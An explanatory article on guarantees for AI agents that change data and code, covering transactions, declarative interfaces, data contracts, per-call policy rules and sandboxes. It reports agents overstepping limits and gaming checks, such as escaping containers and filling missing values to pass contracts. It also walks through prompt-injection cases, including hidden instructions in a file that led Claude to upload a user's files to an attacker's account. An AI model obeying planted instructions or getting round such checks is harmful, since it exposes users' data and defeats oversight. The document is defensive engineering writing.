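# Safety and correctness guarantees for AI agents that change data and code

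## What these guarantees are and what they protect

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. Companies now let agents repair data pipelines, migrate databases and submit code to production systems. The model will sometimes make mistakes, and anyone who can plant text where it reads can mislead it. Safety and correctness guarantees are intended to make agents usable despite these failures. They are properties of the software around the model (the databases, permissions, sandboxes and checks) that hold whatever the model outputs.

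*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software puts the user's request and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the model only produces text and ordinary software carries out the actions, that software can also block them.

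### A pipeline on taxi data

A data pipeline is a chain of transformations that turns source tables into the tables other systems read. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) uses a small pipeline that runs on New York City's public taxi records. The first source table holds trips, with fields for when the meter started and stopped, the distance, the fare, the tip, and numeric codes for the pickup and drop-off zones, according to the *Data Dictionary* (2025) from NYC TLC, the city's taxi regulator. The second source table defines the zone codes. Each zone approximates a neighbourhood, according to NYC OpenData's *NYC Taxi Zones*.

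Step 1 of the pipeline joins trips to zones, filters the result and writes table A. Step 2 reads A, transforms it and writes table B. Suppose A has one row per trip, with neighbourhood names filled in, B totals the fares by neighbourhood, and a dashboard reads both tables.

The tables live in a lakehouse, a data platform that keeps tables as files in cloud storage and runs separate computing engines over them. A catalog, itself a database, records which files make up the current version of each table. Common table formats such as Apache Iceberg make it safe to replace one table: a reader gets the old version or the new one, never a mixture. But this pipeline replaces two. Here is a night on which an agent's run fails between them, with invented clock times:

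| Time | Event | Tables in production |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent starts the run | Monday's A, Monday's B |
| 02:04 | Step 1 finishes and replaces A | Tuesday's A, Monday's B |
| 02:05 | Step 2 crashes before it writes B | Tuesday's A, Monday's B |
| 08:00 | The dashboard joins A to B | Tuesday's A, Monday's B |

The totals on the dashboard no longer match the underlying trips, but the storage layer reports no error because A and B are each valid tables. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* that such an error can spread through downstream systems without warning. A human engineer's buggy code would cause the same problem, but agents cause it more often because they work by trial and error, and failed runs are a normal part of that method.

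### Guarantees and success rates

A guarantee for this pipeline could be that no reader of production ever gets a new A with an old B. If the platform enforces this, it holds even when the agent writes bad code or stops halfway. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the platform, and a proper statement of it includes them.

"The agent left A and B matching in 99.9% of test runs" is a measurement of behaviour rather than a guarantee, and at scale the remaining 0.1% adds up. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations on one lakehouse platform, Bauplan, open hundreds of thousands of data branches per week. Each branch is roughly one isolated attempt at a change. At 100,000 attempts a week, a 99.9% success rate means about a hundred mismatched pairs of tables every week. Chains of agents fare worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural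 Boundaries* (2026) calculates that if each agent is right 94.3% of the time, a chain of *n* agents is right 0.943ⁿ of the time, or 75% for five agents and 56% for ten. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no agent catches another's, so a real chain may do better.

A measured rate applies only to the inputs used to measure it, and an attacker will choose different ones. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that attackers can search systematically for harmless-looking text that makes a model break its policy. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly.

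*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that because the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs, safety properties for agents should take the form "the agent violates the policy with probability less than ε". One of its examples is a chance below 0.01 that an agent reads data without first authenticating. This is a sensible way to describe the agent, but it seems too weak as a standard for the database, because a working permission check reduces that probability to zero for every agent. Probabilistic bounds look more useful for properties that no simple check can verify, such as whether a written summary is fair.

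*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic reason why good average performance is not enough. Automation's benefits accumulate slowly over many successes, but a user can lose everything in one failure, as when an agent deletes a production database. People deciding whether to adopt agents therefore look at the worst case, and better average performance does little to reassure them.

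Guarantees are narrow, though. The one about A and B does not cover whether the fares are right. An agent that doubles every fare and then completes both steps still meets the guarantee, because it leaves a new A with a new B.

### The trusted base

A guarantee's trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold (security engineers say "trusted computing base"). For the taxi pipeline, the base includes the cloud storage, the table format, the catalog and the platform code that decides when new tables become visible. If the guarantee concerns what a step's code can reach, the base also includes the sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. The model is not part of the base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes no assumptions about the model's behaviour or its resistance to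 manipulation. For security, it relies on the policy, a correct trusted base, and the assumption that actions pass through that base.

The last assumption is easy to break without noticing. An agent given a storage key for debugging can overwrite table A's files without going through the catalog. Codex has a milder version of the problem. Bolin explains that its sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from outside servers must provide their own protection.

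A trusted base should be small enough for people to audit. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes one made up of a parser, a permission engine, a component that labels and checks information flows, tool adapters and an append-only log, none of which may depend on a language model. Using a second model to approve the agent's actions would break this rule, because the guarantee would then hold only if the second model never erred.

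Ang and colleagues tested such a judge by asking GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, frontier models at the time, whether database queries violated a trivial policy, such as keeping an average quantity below 30. Over 13 benchmark queries, the models reached an F1 score of 0.4. (F1 combines missed violations and false alarms into one number, and a perfect judge scores 1.) The models saw only the first hundred rows of each result, which makes a rule about an average harder to check, and stronger models have appeared since. In the paper's alternative, a rewriting layer compiles the policy into the query, and the database enforces it deterministically, without a judge and with almost no slowdown.

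Trusting a component does not make it correct. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* explicitly assumes Iceberg's single-table guarantees and does not prove them again. Sheng and colleagues also modelled their own design in Alloy, a tool for finding counterexamples to a specification, and found one. *GitLake* describes how a second agent can build on the leftovers of a failed run and later merge an inconsistent set of tables into production. The fault is in the platform's design, so a flawless AI model would not remove it.

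### What a transaction promises

Databases have long handled a version of the half-finished run problem with transactions, which are groups of operations that take effect together or not at all. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where a deal binds all the parties or none of them.

The standard example, which PostgreSQL's *Transactions* also uses, is a payment of $100 from Alice's account to Bob's. It takes at least two writes, a debit and a credit. *Atomicity* means that both happen or neither does, so if the machine crashes after the debit, the database undoes the debit. *Consistency* means that the transaction cannot leave the data in a state that breaks a declared rule. In *Sample Code*, from Stanford's database course CS145, the rule is that no balance may fall below zero. If Alice has $50 and the application tries to send $100, the database rejects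 the debit, and neither the debit nor the credit takes effect. *Isolation* means that transactions running at the same time do not see each other's unfinished work, so a program that adds up all the balances never sees the accounts after the debit but before the credit. *Durability* means that a crash cannot lose the payment once the database has reported it complete, because the database writes the change to permanent storage before reporting it.

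A transaction's settlement is the moment its effects become permanent or visible to others. Database manuals call this "commit", but version control uses that word for something else.

The rule against negative balances is the part of the example that matters most for agents, because the database enforces it whatever the program using it tries to do, even if that program is a language model. But the database enforces only the rules that someone has written. If an agent sends $20 of Alice's money to the wrong Bob, the transfer can still satisfy all four properties.

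The taxi pipeline cannot simply run inside a database transaction, because a lakehouse separates storage, execution and query language, which a traditional database controls together. One step may be in SQL and the next in Python, each on short-lived machines, and the table format protects only individual writes. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026) conclude in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* that database techniques do not transfer directly and that the platform has to rebuild them.

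### Words borrowed from version control

The rebuilding relies on ideas from Git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code. A *snapshot* is the unchangeable state of one table at one moment, so Monday's A and Tuesday's A are different snapshots. A *commit* records a version of the whole state by listing the snapshot of every table, and it points to the version before it.

A *branch* is a separately writable line of versions that shares unchanged data with the version it started from. Opening a branch is fast because no data is copied; in *GitLake*, 95% of branch creations take about 80 milliseconds or less. A *merge* applies a branch's changes to another branch, usually production. On Bauplan, a merge updates the catalog and leaves the table files where they are.

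*Rollback* means returning state the system controls to an earlier version, such as restoring Monday's A and B. *Compensation* is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. Gray gives the example of someone who is paid too little, which is corrected by another transaction that pays the difference. He also distinguishes "real" actions, which nobody can undo, such as those performed by cash dispensers and airplane wings. Likewise, if the taxi dashboard emails the wrong totals to a hundred people at 08:05, rolling back the tables at 08:10 will not recall the emails.

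### Four concerns and four mechanisms

Tagliabue and Greco divide concerns about agents on a lakehouse into trust, which covers what the agent can access, and correctness, which covers what it can break. Either can apply to data or code.

| | Data | Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Can the agent access data it should not? *Declarative input and output* | Can it run untrusted packages or reach malicious websites? *Isolated function runtime* |
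| **Correctness** | Can it damage production data? *Transactional runs* | Can it push silent bugs to production? *Verify-then-merge* |

With declarative input and output, a step's code names the tables it needs and the platform reads and writes them, so the agent never accesses the storage directly. The function runtime runs each step as a separate process without internet access, and the platform can check the step's packages against an approved list. A transactional run writes to a temporary branch and merges it into production only if every step succeeds. On the night in the timeline, this would have left Monday's A and B in place. Verify-then-merge adds a verifier, a program outside the agent's control that examines the branch and accepts or rejects it.

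Tagliabue and Greco answer "no" to all four questions. Both work at Bauplan Labs, which sells a platform built on these mechanisms, so their answers deserve scrutiny. "No" is a fair answer on damage to production data, as long as the trusted base works and the agent lacks permission to merge into production by itself. They concede that agents can push silent bugs, but no more than humans can, they say. Even that depends on the verifier, since one that checks only for missing values would pass the doubled fares.

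The answer on data access also overlooks what an agent can infer from permitted queries. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that may see only totals. It asks for a department's travel costs and then for the same total without one employee. Both queries obey the rule, but subtracting one total from the other reveals that employee's spending. The table also omits what an agent does outside the lakehouse, such as making payments. The paper's evidence is a working prototype that repairs a broken pipeline, presented as a demonstration of feasibility and not as a benchmark.

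### Accidents, misleading input and deliberate misbehaviour

How much a mechanism helps depends partly on why the output is bad. The simplest cause is an accident, such as when the agent misreads an error log and picks the wrong version of a library. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats such mistakes as fairly manageable because, without an adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.

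Misleading input involves an attacker. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "agent hijacking" when someone plants malicious instructions in data that an agent may read. An attacker has little room for such instructions in the taxi trips, which are nearly all timestamps, amounts and codes, but has more in error messages and package documentation.

Deliberate misbehaviour occurs when the model pursues something other than its task, and it can occur without an outsider's involvement. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists this risk separately from attacks through data and from models with planted backdoors. Its examples are misaligned objectives and specification gaming, in which a model meets a goal as written but defeats its purpose.

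All-or-nothing publication protects against all of these causes because it works the same way whatever made step 2 stop. A verifier's protection depends more on the cause. If it rejects B whenever a fare is missing, it will catch a careless agent that loses some fares, but a hijacked agent, or one that games its instructions, can pass by filling the gaps with zeros. Permissions have a similar weakness. They stop an agent that tries to open the payroll table by mistake, but a hijacked agent can still do damage with the tables it is allowed to read. If it also has an open network connection, it can send their contents to a stranger without breaking any access rule. Cutting the connection prevents this, whether the cause is a mistake, a planted instruction or the model itself.

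## Limit what the agent can ask for with declarative interfaces

An agent that replaces table A by hand has to find the right storage folder, write the new files in the right format, register them in the catalog and delete any leftover files. Any step can go wrong, and a mistyped folder name can overwrite a different table. With a declarative interface, the agent states the result it wants ("table A holds the output of this function"), and the platform chooses and performs the steps. The agent can still ask for the wrong result, but it cannot overwrite the wrong folder because it cannot specify a folder.

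The steps can still fail, but the platform's code now carries them out, so that code becomes part of the trusted base. Engineers can write and test it once, whereas an agent would otherwise work out the steps again on every run.

### Evidence from office software

*From Imperative to Declarative* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2026) measured the effect of such a change on agents that operate Word, Excel and PowerPoint. These agents normally click through menus as a person does. To make every slide's background blue, an agent goes through the Design tab, Format Background, Solid fill and the colour menu, then clicks Blue and Apply to All. With the Declarative Model Interface (DMI), the agent asks only for Blue and Apply to All, and the software finds the route to them. The agent can also ask for a state, such as a scrollbar at 80%, or for the text that a control contains.

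DMI needs a map of each application, which a program builds in advance by clicking controls and recording what each click reveals. The same colour button can change the colour of the font or the outline, depending on which menu led to it, so the map has to distinguish these routes.

The test used 27 tasks, each run three times with GPT-5. The agent succeeded in 44.4% of attempts by clicking alone and in 74.1% with DMI. In successful runs, the average number of model calls fell from 8.16 to 4.61. When Wang and colleagues put the map in the clicking agent's prompt without the new interface, the agent succeeded in 42.0% of attempts, so access to the map does not explain the gain.

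The causes of failure also changed. Of the 45 failures with clicking alone, 21 were errors in finding or operating controls. With DMI, 17 of the 21 failures came from misunderstanding the task or what a control does. For instance, the agent did not account for Excel applying conditional formatting to blank cells in the selected region.

This is a small set of tasks, and newer models may click more reliably than GPT-5. More importantly for safety, the agent could still click whenever DMI did not cover an action, so DMI raised the success rate but did not make any action impossible. To provide a guarantee, the platform also has to block the other ways the agent can act.

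### The taxi pipeline as code

Bauplan closes them by accepting pipelines only in a particular form. Here is the taxi pipeline, adapted from the version that Tagliabue and Greco give, with two helper functions standing in for the actual transformations:

```python
@bauplan.model(name="A", materialization="REPLACE")
@bauplan.python("3.10", pip={"pandas": "2.0"})
def named_trips(trips=bauplan.Model("taxi_trips"),
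                zones=bauplan.Model("taxi_zones")):
    return add_zone_names(trips, zones)

@bauplan.model(name="B", materialization="REPLACE")
@bauplan.python("3.11", pip={"pandas": "1.5.3"})
def fares_by_zone(a=bauplan.Model("named_trips")):
    return total_fares(a)
```

Each function takes one or more tables and returns one table. Its parameters name the tables it needs, and from them the platform infers that the second function depends on the first. The lines that begin with `@` declare the output table's name, the Python version and the packages, and `REPLACE` means that the new table replaces the old one. Each function runs in its own environment, so the two can use different versions of pandas, a Python library for tables.

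When someone starts a run, the platform fetches the rows of the two source tables and passes them to the first function. It writes the returned table to storage, then does the same for the second function. Nothing in the code refers to a file, a storage address or a password, so the agent needs no storage key.

Tagliabue and colleagues contrast this with a step written for Airflow, a common tool for scheduling pipelines, in which the function itself writes its output to storage. An agent that maintains such a pipeline needs access to the files, the infrastructure that runs Python and, for debugging, a SQL engine. Someone has to set up and audit permissions for all three. If the process fails just before the function returns, nobody can tell from the code what state the data is in.

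The restriction applies only to a function's inputs and outputs. Inside the function, the agent can write any Python, including code that tries to open a network connection, so the platform also has to isolate the process.

### Packages and permissions at one entry point

All runs on Bauplan go through one operation, `bauplan.run`, and the platform can inspect the declarations before it starts anything. It checks the declared packages against an allowlist and refuses the run if any package is not on the list.

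Declared packages also make some repairs easy to review. In Tagliabue and Greco's demonstration, a simulated clash between pandas 2.0 and the newly released NumPy 2.0, a numerical library, caused the pipeline to fail. An agent can fix such a fault by changing a version number in the declaration, and a reviewer can see the change at a glance.

An allowlist can still let an agent install dangerous packages, although Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that it makes this impossible. An approved package may be malicious or depend on one that is. If the list approves a name without fixing a version, it also approves every future release, whatever the release contains. The list covers only what the code declares, so the sandbox must stop a function from downloading anything else while it runs.

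The platform applies role-based permissions at the same point. Each API key, which identifies a caller to the platform, has a role that determines which operations the platform will perform. A role for an agent that repairs the taxi pipeline might let it read the two taxi tables, create branches and run pipelines on those branches, but not read the payroll table or merge into production. Since the platform performs every read, it can check the role before it fetches any rows. A declaration can also list the columns a step needs, so in principle the platform could check permissions for individual columns.

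### Data contracts

A function that returns a table may still return one that the next function cannot use. A data contract is a machine-checkable statement of the columns, types and properties that a table must have. Montana, Marc and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Usual Type(s)*, describe how Bauplan attaches contracts to pipeline functions. In their notation, a contract for the part of the trips table that step 1 uses could look like this:

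```python
class Trips(TableSchema):
    pickup_zone: Annotated[Int64, Required]
    fare: Annotated[Float64, Required]
```

`Int64` is a whole number, `Float64` is a number with a fractional part, and `Required` forbids missing values. A contract can also restrict a column to a list of permitted values.

The platform checks contracts at three moments. While the agent writes the code, an ordinary type checker on its machine looks for obvious mismatches, such as a call to an operation that tables do not have. When the platform builds the plan for a run, it compares each function's output contract with what the next function expects, and compares the contracts for source tables with the catalog. After a function runs, the machine that ran it checks the actual data before storing the result. Sheng and colleagues base this order on the principle that a run should never fail later if it could have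 failed earlier. An early failure wastes less computation and gives the agent a clearer error message.

Now suppose some new trips arrive without a pickup zone, and the script that loads them uses pandas. By default, pandas turns a column of integers into floats if any value is missing, so zone 132 becomes 132.0. Without a contract, step 1 might still run. If it converts the codes to text before matching them with the zones table, "132.0" does not match "132", and the trip disappears from A without an error.

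With the contract, the type checker still finds no error, because nobody has changed the pipeline's code and the type checker doesn't read the catalog. The planning check catches the problem because the catalog now lists `pickup_zone` as a float and the contract requires an integer. The platform then rejects the run before either step starts.

A float can also enter the pipeline in other ways:

| Where the float comes from | When the platform catches it |
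|---|---|
| The column's type changes in the source table | When it builds the plan |
| The agent redeclares a column of A as a float, but step 2 still expects an integer | When it builds the plan |
| Step 1's contract declares an integer, but its code produces floats | Before it stores A |

The last case has to wait because the platform generally cannot predict what arbitrary Python code will return. SQL steps aren't checked at the earliest stage because the platform doesn't use their contracts until planning. Sometimes a conversion is intentional, as when a step rounds a total up to whole dollars. The code can then convert the type explicitly, or the platform can convert it before storage if the rules allow it.

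Other pipeline tools check fewer things or check them later. According to Montana and colleagues, contracts in dbt, a widely used tool for SQL pipelines, cover only SQL models, and neither dbt nor its rival Dagster checks types across SQL and Python steps before a run. Drawing on millions of production jobs at Bauplan, where they work, they call mismatches between steps a recurring cause of failure. They do not report how many failures Bauplan's contracts have prevented, and the new version was still in beta when they wrote.

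### Rules checked at each tool call

Many agents work through general tools, such as one that sends an email or one that makes a payment. The same idea applies there if software checks each call before the tool runs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system of this kind. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's own account on Slack, a messaging service. Once the agent has looked up the account name, "alice", this rule applies (in Progent's grammar, with an invented message):

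```
allow send_slack_msg
when { to == "alice" }
fallback return "Slack messages may go only to alice."
```

The rule allows one tool, only when the recipient is "alice", and it doesn't restrict the text. The fallback determines what happens when a call is blocked. In this case, the agent receives an error message. Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. In the example, one email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The agent obeys and calls `send_email`, but the call fails because no rule allows that tool. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

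Writing rules for every request by hand would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Planted text could influence these proposals, so Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true. Let C(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P permits. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if C(P′) ⊆ C(P), meaning it permits no new calls. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions cannot grow between approvals, whatever the model proposes.

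Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. These runs approved every proposed expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The figures therefore measure how well a model writes policies, not the guarantee, which depends on someone refusing bad expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 assessment of such defences, warns that planted text in tool results may loosen a policy during an update. The solver detects the loosening, but under automatic approval nothing stops it. When a person reviewed the policies and the expansions, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

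*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model, Gemma 4 26B. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Most of the successful attacks exploited requests such as paying a bill "like last month". Such requests do not name a recipient, so a policy based on them cannot restrict who gets paid.

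Their own system, NOMOS, takes its rules from an organisation's written policy. One rule permits payments only to parties that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. With NOMOS, no attack reached its goal, and the agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks. The comparison comes from a competitor of the other system and covers 16 tasks, and the difference between the two systems on ordinary tasks is not statistically significant. The payment rule also refused a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, and in 8 of 288 attack runs it let the agent make the planted payment to a different, familiar payee.

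NOMOS also uses a language model to draft its rules, and many drafts were unusable. In an airline customer-service test, 37% of the candidate rules had structural defects. In a similar fault, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could proceed. NOMOS finds such faults by comparing the rules with the tools' definitions, without a language model. With the repaired rules, the share of state-changing calls that violated the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%.

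A deterministic system enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness."

### Requests that pass every check

Suppose step 2 should total fares by pickup neighbourhood, but the agent groups them by drop-off neighbourhood. Both columns contain text and the totals are still numbers, so B satisfies its contract at all three moments. Montana and colleagues describe a related error in which two tables have a column of the same name and type, but some categories have already been dropped from one table. An analysis that joins them can look right but be incomplete.

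Their remedy is to record in the contract which table a column comes from. This helps a reader who wonders which column the author meant, but it helps less if the author is an agent that has misunderstood the task, because the agent will record the wrong origin. Contracts can also prompt a bad repair. An agent that sees the error about `pickup_zone` can fill the missing codes with zero and convert the column back to integers. The contract then passes, even though those trips are now assigned to a zone that does not exist. The verifier has to catch this by checking what the values mean.

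Permission rules can fail in a different way, by allowing a series of individually permitted calls that together leak data. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a table of customer complaints and to post bug reports to a public forum. An attacker plants an instruction in package documentation telling the agent to include sample data with its report, and the agent reads ten complaints and posts them. A rule that checks only the current call's tool and arguments allows both calls because it has no record of where the posted text came from.

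*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps when rules take earlier calls into account. For example, a refund rule can require the agent to list the transactions first, then permit payments only to senders and for amounts on that list. The evaluation assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and checked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. On 212 attacks that misuse tools the task needs, a list of permitted tools blocked 32.4%, while rules that consider earlier calls blocked 64.6%. Most of the remaining attacks worked through what the agent wrote, such as a false statement in a report it was supposed to produce. To catch disclosures that build up over several calls, the system needs to check the whole task before anything leaves it.

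The third example comes from declared infrastructure. Terraform is a widely used tool that creates databases, servers and networks from a text description. Suppose the description of the production database begins with the first line below, and an agent that is tidying up names changes it to the second:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "taxi"  { ... }
resource "aws_db_instance" "trips" { ... }
```

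The edit changes only a label, and the database's settings stay the same. But Terraform uses the label to match the description to the real database. After the edit, Terraform's records contain a database called "taxi" that is no longer in the description, and the description contains a database called "trips" that does not exist yet. Terraform's plan is therefore to destroy "taxi" and create "trips", which will be empty. A reviewer who sees only the edit could easily approve it.

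Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting would not protect the database here, because it is part of the block with the old label and disappears from the description together with that label. The correct edit adds a `moved` block to record that the old and new labels refer to the same database. Deletion protection in the cloud service would also prevent the loss.

Declarative interfaces are useful because the caller does not choose the steps, but that is also the source of the danger. A small change in the description can lead to a drastic step, so the check has to examine the plan as well as the edit. Terraform can output its plan in a machine-readable form, and a simple rule can reject any plan that deletes a database, regardless of the edit.

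### What the restriction costs

If a function can only take tables and return one table, a step cannot update a single row in place, look up an address with an outside service or send an email. Some of the rule's limits are easy to work around. A separate process can load the addresses into a table first, and a step that should produce two tables can be split into two steps. Montana and colleagues argue that the rule does not significantly limit the shape of pipelines, and dbt already works in much the same way. For scheduled pipelines, these limits seem small compared with the errors the rule prevents.

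General-purpose agents give up more when limited to declarative interfaces. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a tool such as `send_money(recipient, amount)` is easy to constrain with a rule, because its arguments show what the call will do. The argument to `run_python(source)` is a whole program, so constraining it requires working out what that program does. In their tests on long tasks, an agent under Sapien's rules came within 4% of the success rate of an agent without them. But both agents had `run_python` removed, so the comparison doesn't show how much they lost without it. The rules also took time to generate, and the average task lasted 679 seconds instead of 548.

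Narrow interfaces also take work to build. DMI required about a day and a half of manual effort for each application, and its map is specific to one version of the software. DMI cannot express tasks such as freehand drawing, so Wang and colleagues let the agent fall back on clicking.

A fallback is reasonable for editing slides, where the user can see and undo a mistake. On production data, it would bring back the errors the interface prevents. It would be better to let the agent write free-form code against an isolated copy of the data and accept changes to production only through the narrow interface.

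## Run the agent's code in a sandbox

Declaring a pipeline step's inputs and outputs does not restrict the Python code inside it. That code could still search the machine for passwords or post the trips table to a website. Blocking dangerous commands by name is a weak defence, because a program can usually get the same effect in another way. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study in which 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 such blocklists from GitHub were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A sandbox limits what the code can reach while it runs, whatever commands it uses.

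### The taxi pipeline's function runtime

According to Tagliabue and Greco, each step's process on Bauplan has no internet access and is isolated from its host machine and from the other steps. The process doesn't need a connection because the platform reads and writes the tables. If a malicious release of an approved package gets into step 1, it can falsify the fares in A, but it can't send the trips to an outside server.

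The runtime covers only the pipeline's steps. In Tagliabue and Greco's prototype, the agent calls its tools by writing short Python programs, which run wherever the agent's loop runs. The loop needs a network connection to reach the model and a key to reach Bauplan, so it needs a separate sandbox with different limits. Tagliabue and Greco don't specify whether the pipeline's steps share an operating-system kernel, which greatly affects how strong the isolation is.

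### Where the boundary lies

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel then carries out the request or refuses it.

A process sandbox runs the program on the computer's own kernel, which restricts what the program can reach. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux work this way. A container, such as Docker's, also uses the computer's kernel but gives the program its own view of the files, processes and network. In both cases, the whole kernel is part of the trusted base. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that if one container can exploit a kernel bug, every container on the machine is at risk.

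Process sandboxes are fast. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one for Linux that ran a command that only prints text in about 6 milliseconds. Docker took 44 times as long, roughly a quarter of a second. The difference matters because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. Common tools such as Python and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. But Wang and Zheng assume the kernel has no exploitable bugs, and recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code on shared servers.

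gVisor adds a second kernel, which is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and so exposes less of the real kernel. Some calls still reach the host, so *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates its isolation as weaker than that of a lightweight virtual machine. gVisor also slows some build tools and can break those that depend on unusual system calls. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that Claude's code runs in gVisor containers when people use the claude.ai website.

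A language runtime can also provide the boundary. A program compiled to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, runs inside a small runtime that confines it to its own memory and lets it reach the outside only through functions the runtime supplies. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) says this design has a smaller attack surface than a container. The runtime has to be correct, and the program and its libraries must be compiled for it. The compilation requirement is a serious restriction for data work, where many Python packages contain compiled C code.

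A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. If the agent's code takes over that kernel, it still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the machine and emulates its few devices. The trusted base consists of the monitor, the host system underneath it and the processor's support for virtual machines. Firecracker, a widely used monitor, boots a machine in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*. Restoring a saved copy of a running machine takes milliseconds, but connecting the agent's tools still takes time, as *SpecBox* (2026) notes.

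Virtual machines also cause practical problems. Anthropic at first ran the whole agent of Claude Cowork, its desktop product for office work, inside a virtual machine. Any failure during start-up made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside the machine and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the machine.

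The better an agent is at breaking out, the more isolation it needs. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that one of the strongest models of 2026 escapes from containers with known weaknesses so reliably that it saturates the test. A well-configured, fully patched container should be harder to escape, but few teams can be sure they have one. A strong agent that runs unattended or reads text from strangers should therefore run in a virtual machine, with or without a container inside it.

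*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which agents escaped from virtual machines as well. Its design runs the agent in one virtual machine and keeps the access rules, credentials and log in another. The processor protects each machine from the other and from the host, so the rules still apply if the agent takes over its own machine. In the prototype, network throughput between the machines was 51–70% lower than between programs sharing one machine. Airlock also needs modified firmware on a particular kind of Arm processor, so most teams can't use it yet.

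### Which files the code can write

A coding agent has to write to the project it is working on, but write access is dangerous when it includes files that other programs run later. A shell runs its startup file whenever the developer opens a terminal, and Git automatically runs scripts called hooks. If a sandboxed command can edit either, the code it adds will later run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access.

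Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks sandboxed commands from writing to these files or to its own settings, even inside the project folder. Codex makes the project's `.git` folder read-only. The sandbox also has to follow links before it checks a path, because a link inside an allowed folder can point to a file outside that folder.

These rules don't protect the project itself, and an agent allowed to write to a folder can usually delete its contents. Claude Cowork has a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion. Sandlock can divert a command's writes to a separate layer, so the original files change only if someone applies those writes instead of discarding them. This works only for files, and Sandlock cannot undo a network request that has already been sent.

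### Which network addresses it can reach

Blocking all network access is the simplest rule and the easiest to check, and it suits the taxi pipeline's steps. But a coding agent often needs to download packages or read documentation, so the usual compromise is a list of allowed domains. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, and a proxy (a relay program outside the sandbox) opens connections only to domains on the list.

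Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that most database drivers ignore the proxy and so cannot connect, even to an allowed host. The suggested fix is to run the command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. For a data engineer, this would remove the sandbox from the commands that touch the data. It seems safer to give the agent a separate database tool with its own narrow permissions.

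An allowed domain can also offer more functions than the agent needs. Claude Cowork's list includes api.anthropic.com because the product cannot work without Anthropic's service. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because api.anthropic.com was on the list.

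Anthropic now uses a proxy to check each request's sender as well as its destination. Requests to its service must carry a token belonging to the virtual machine that sends them, so an attacker's key no longer works. The company concluded that allowing a domain gives access to every function available there. By that reasoning, allowing github.com so an agent can download code may also let it upload data.

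### Where the credentials are kept

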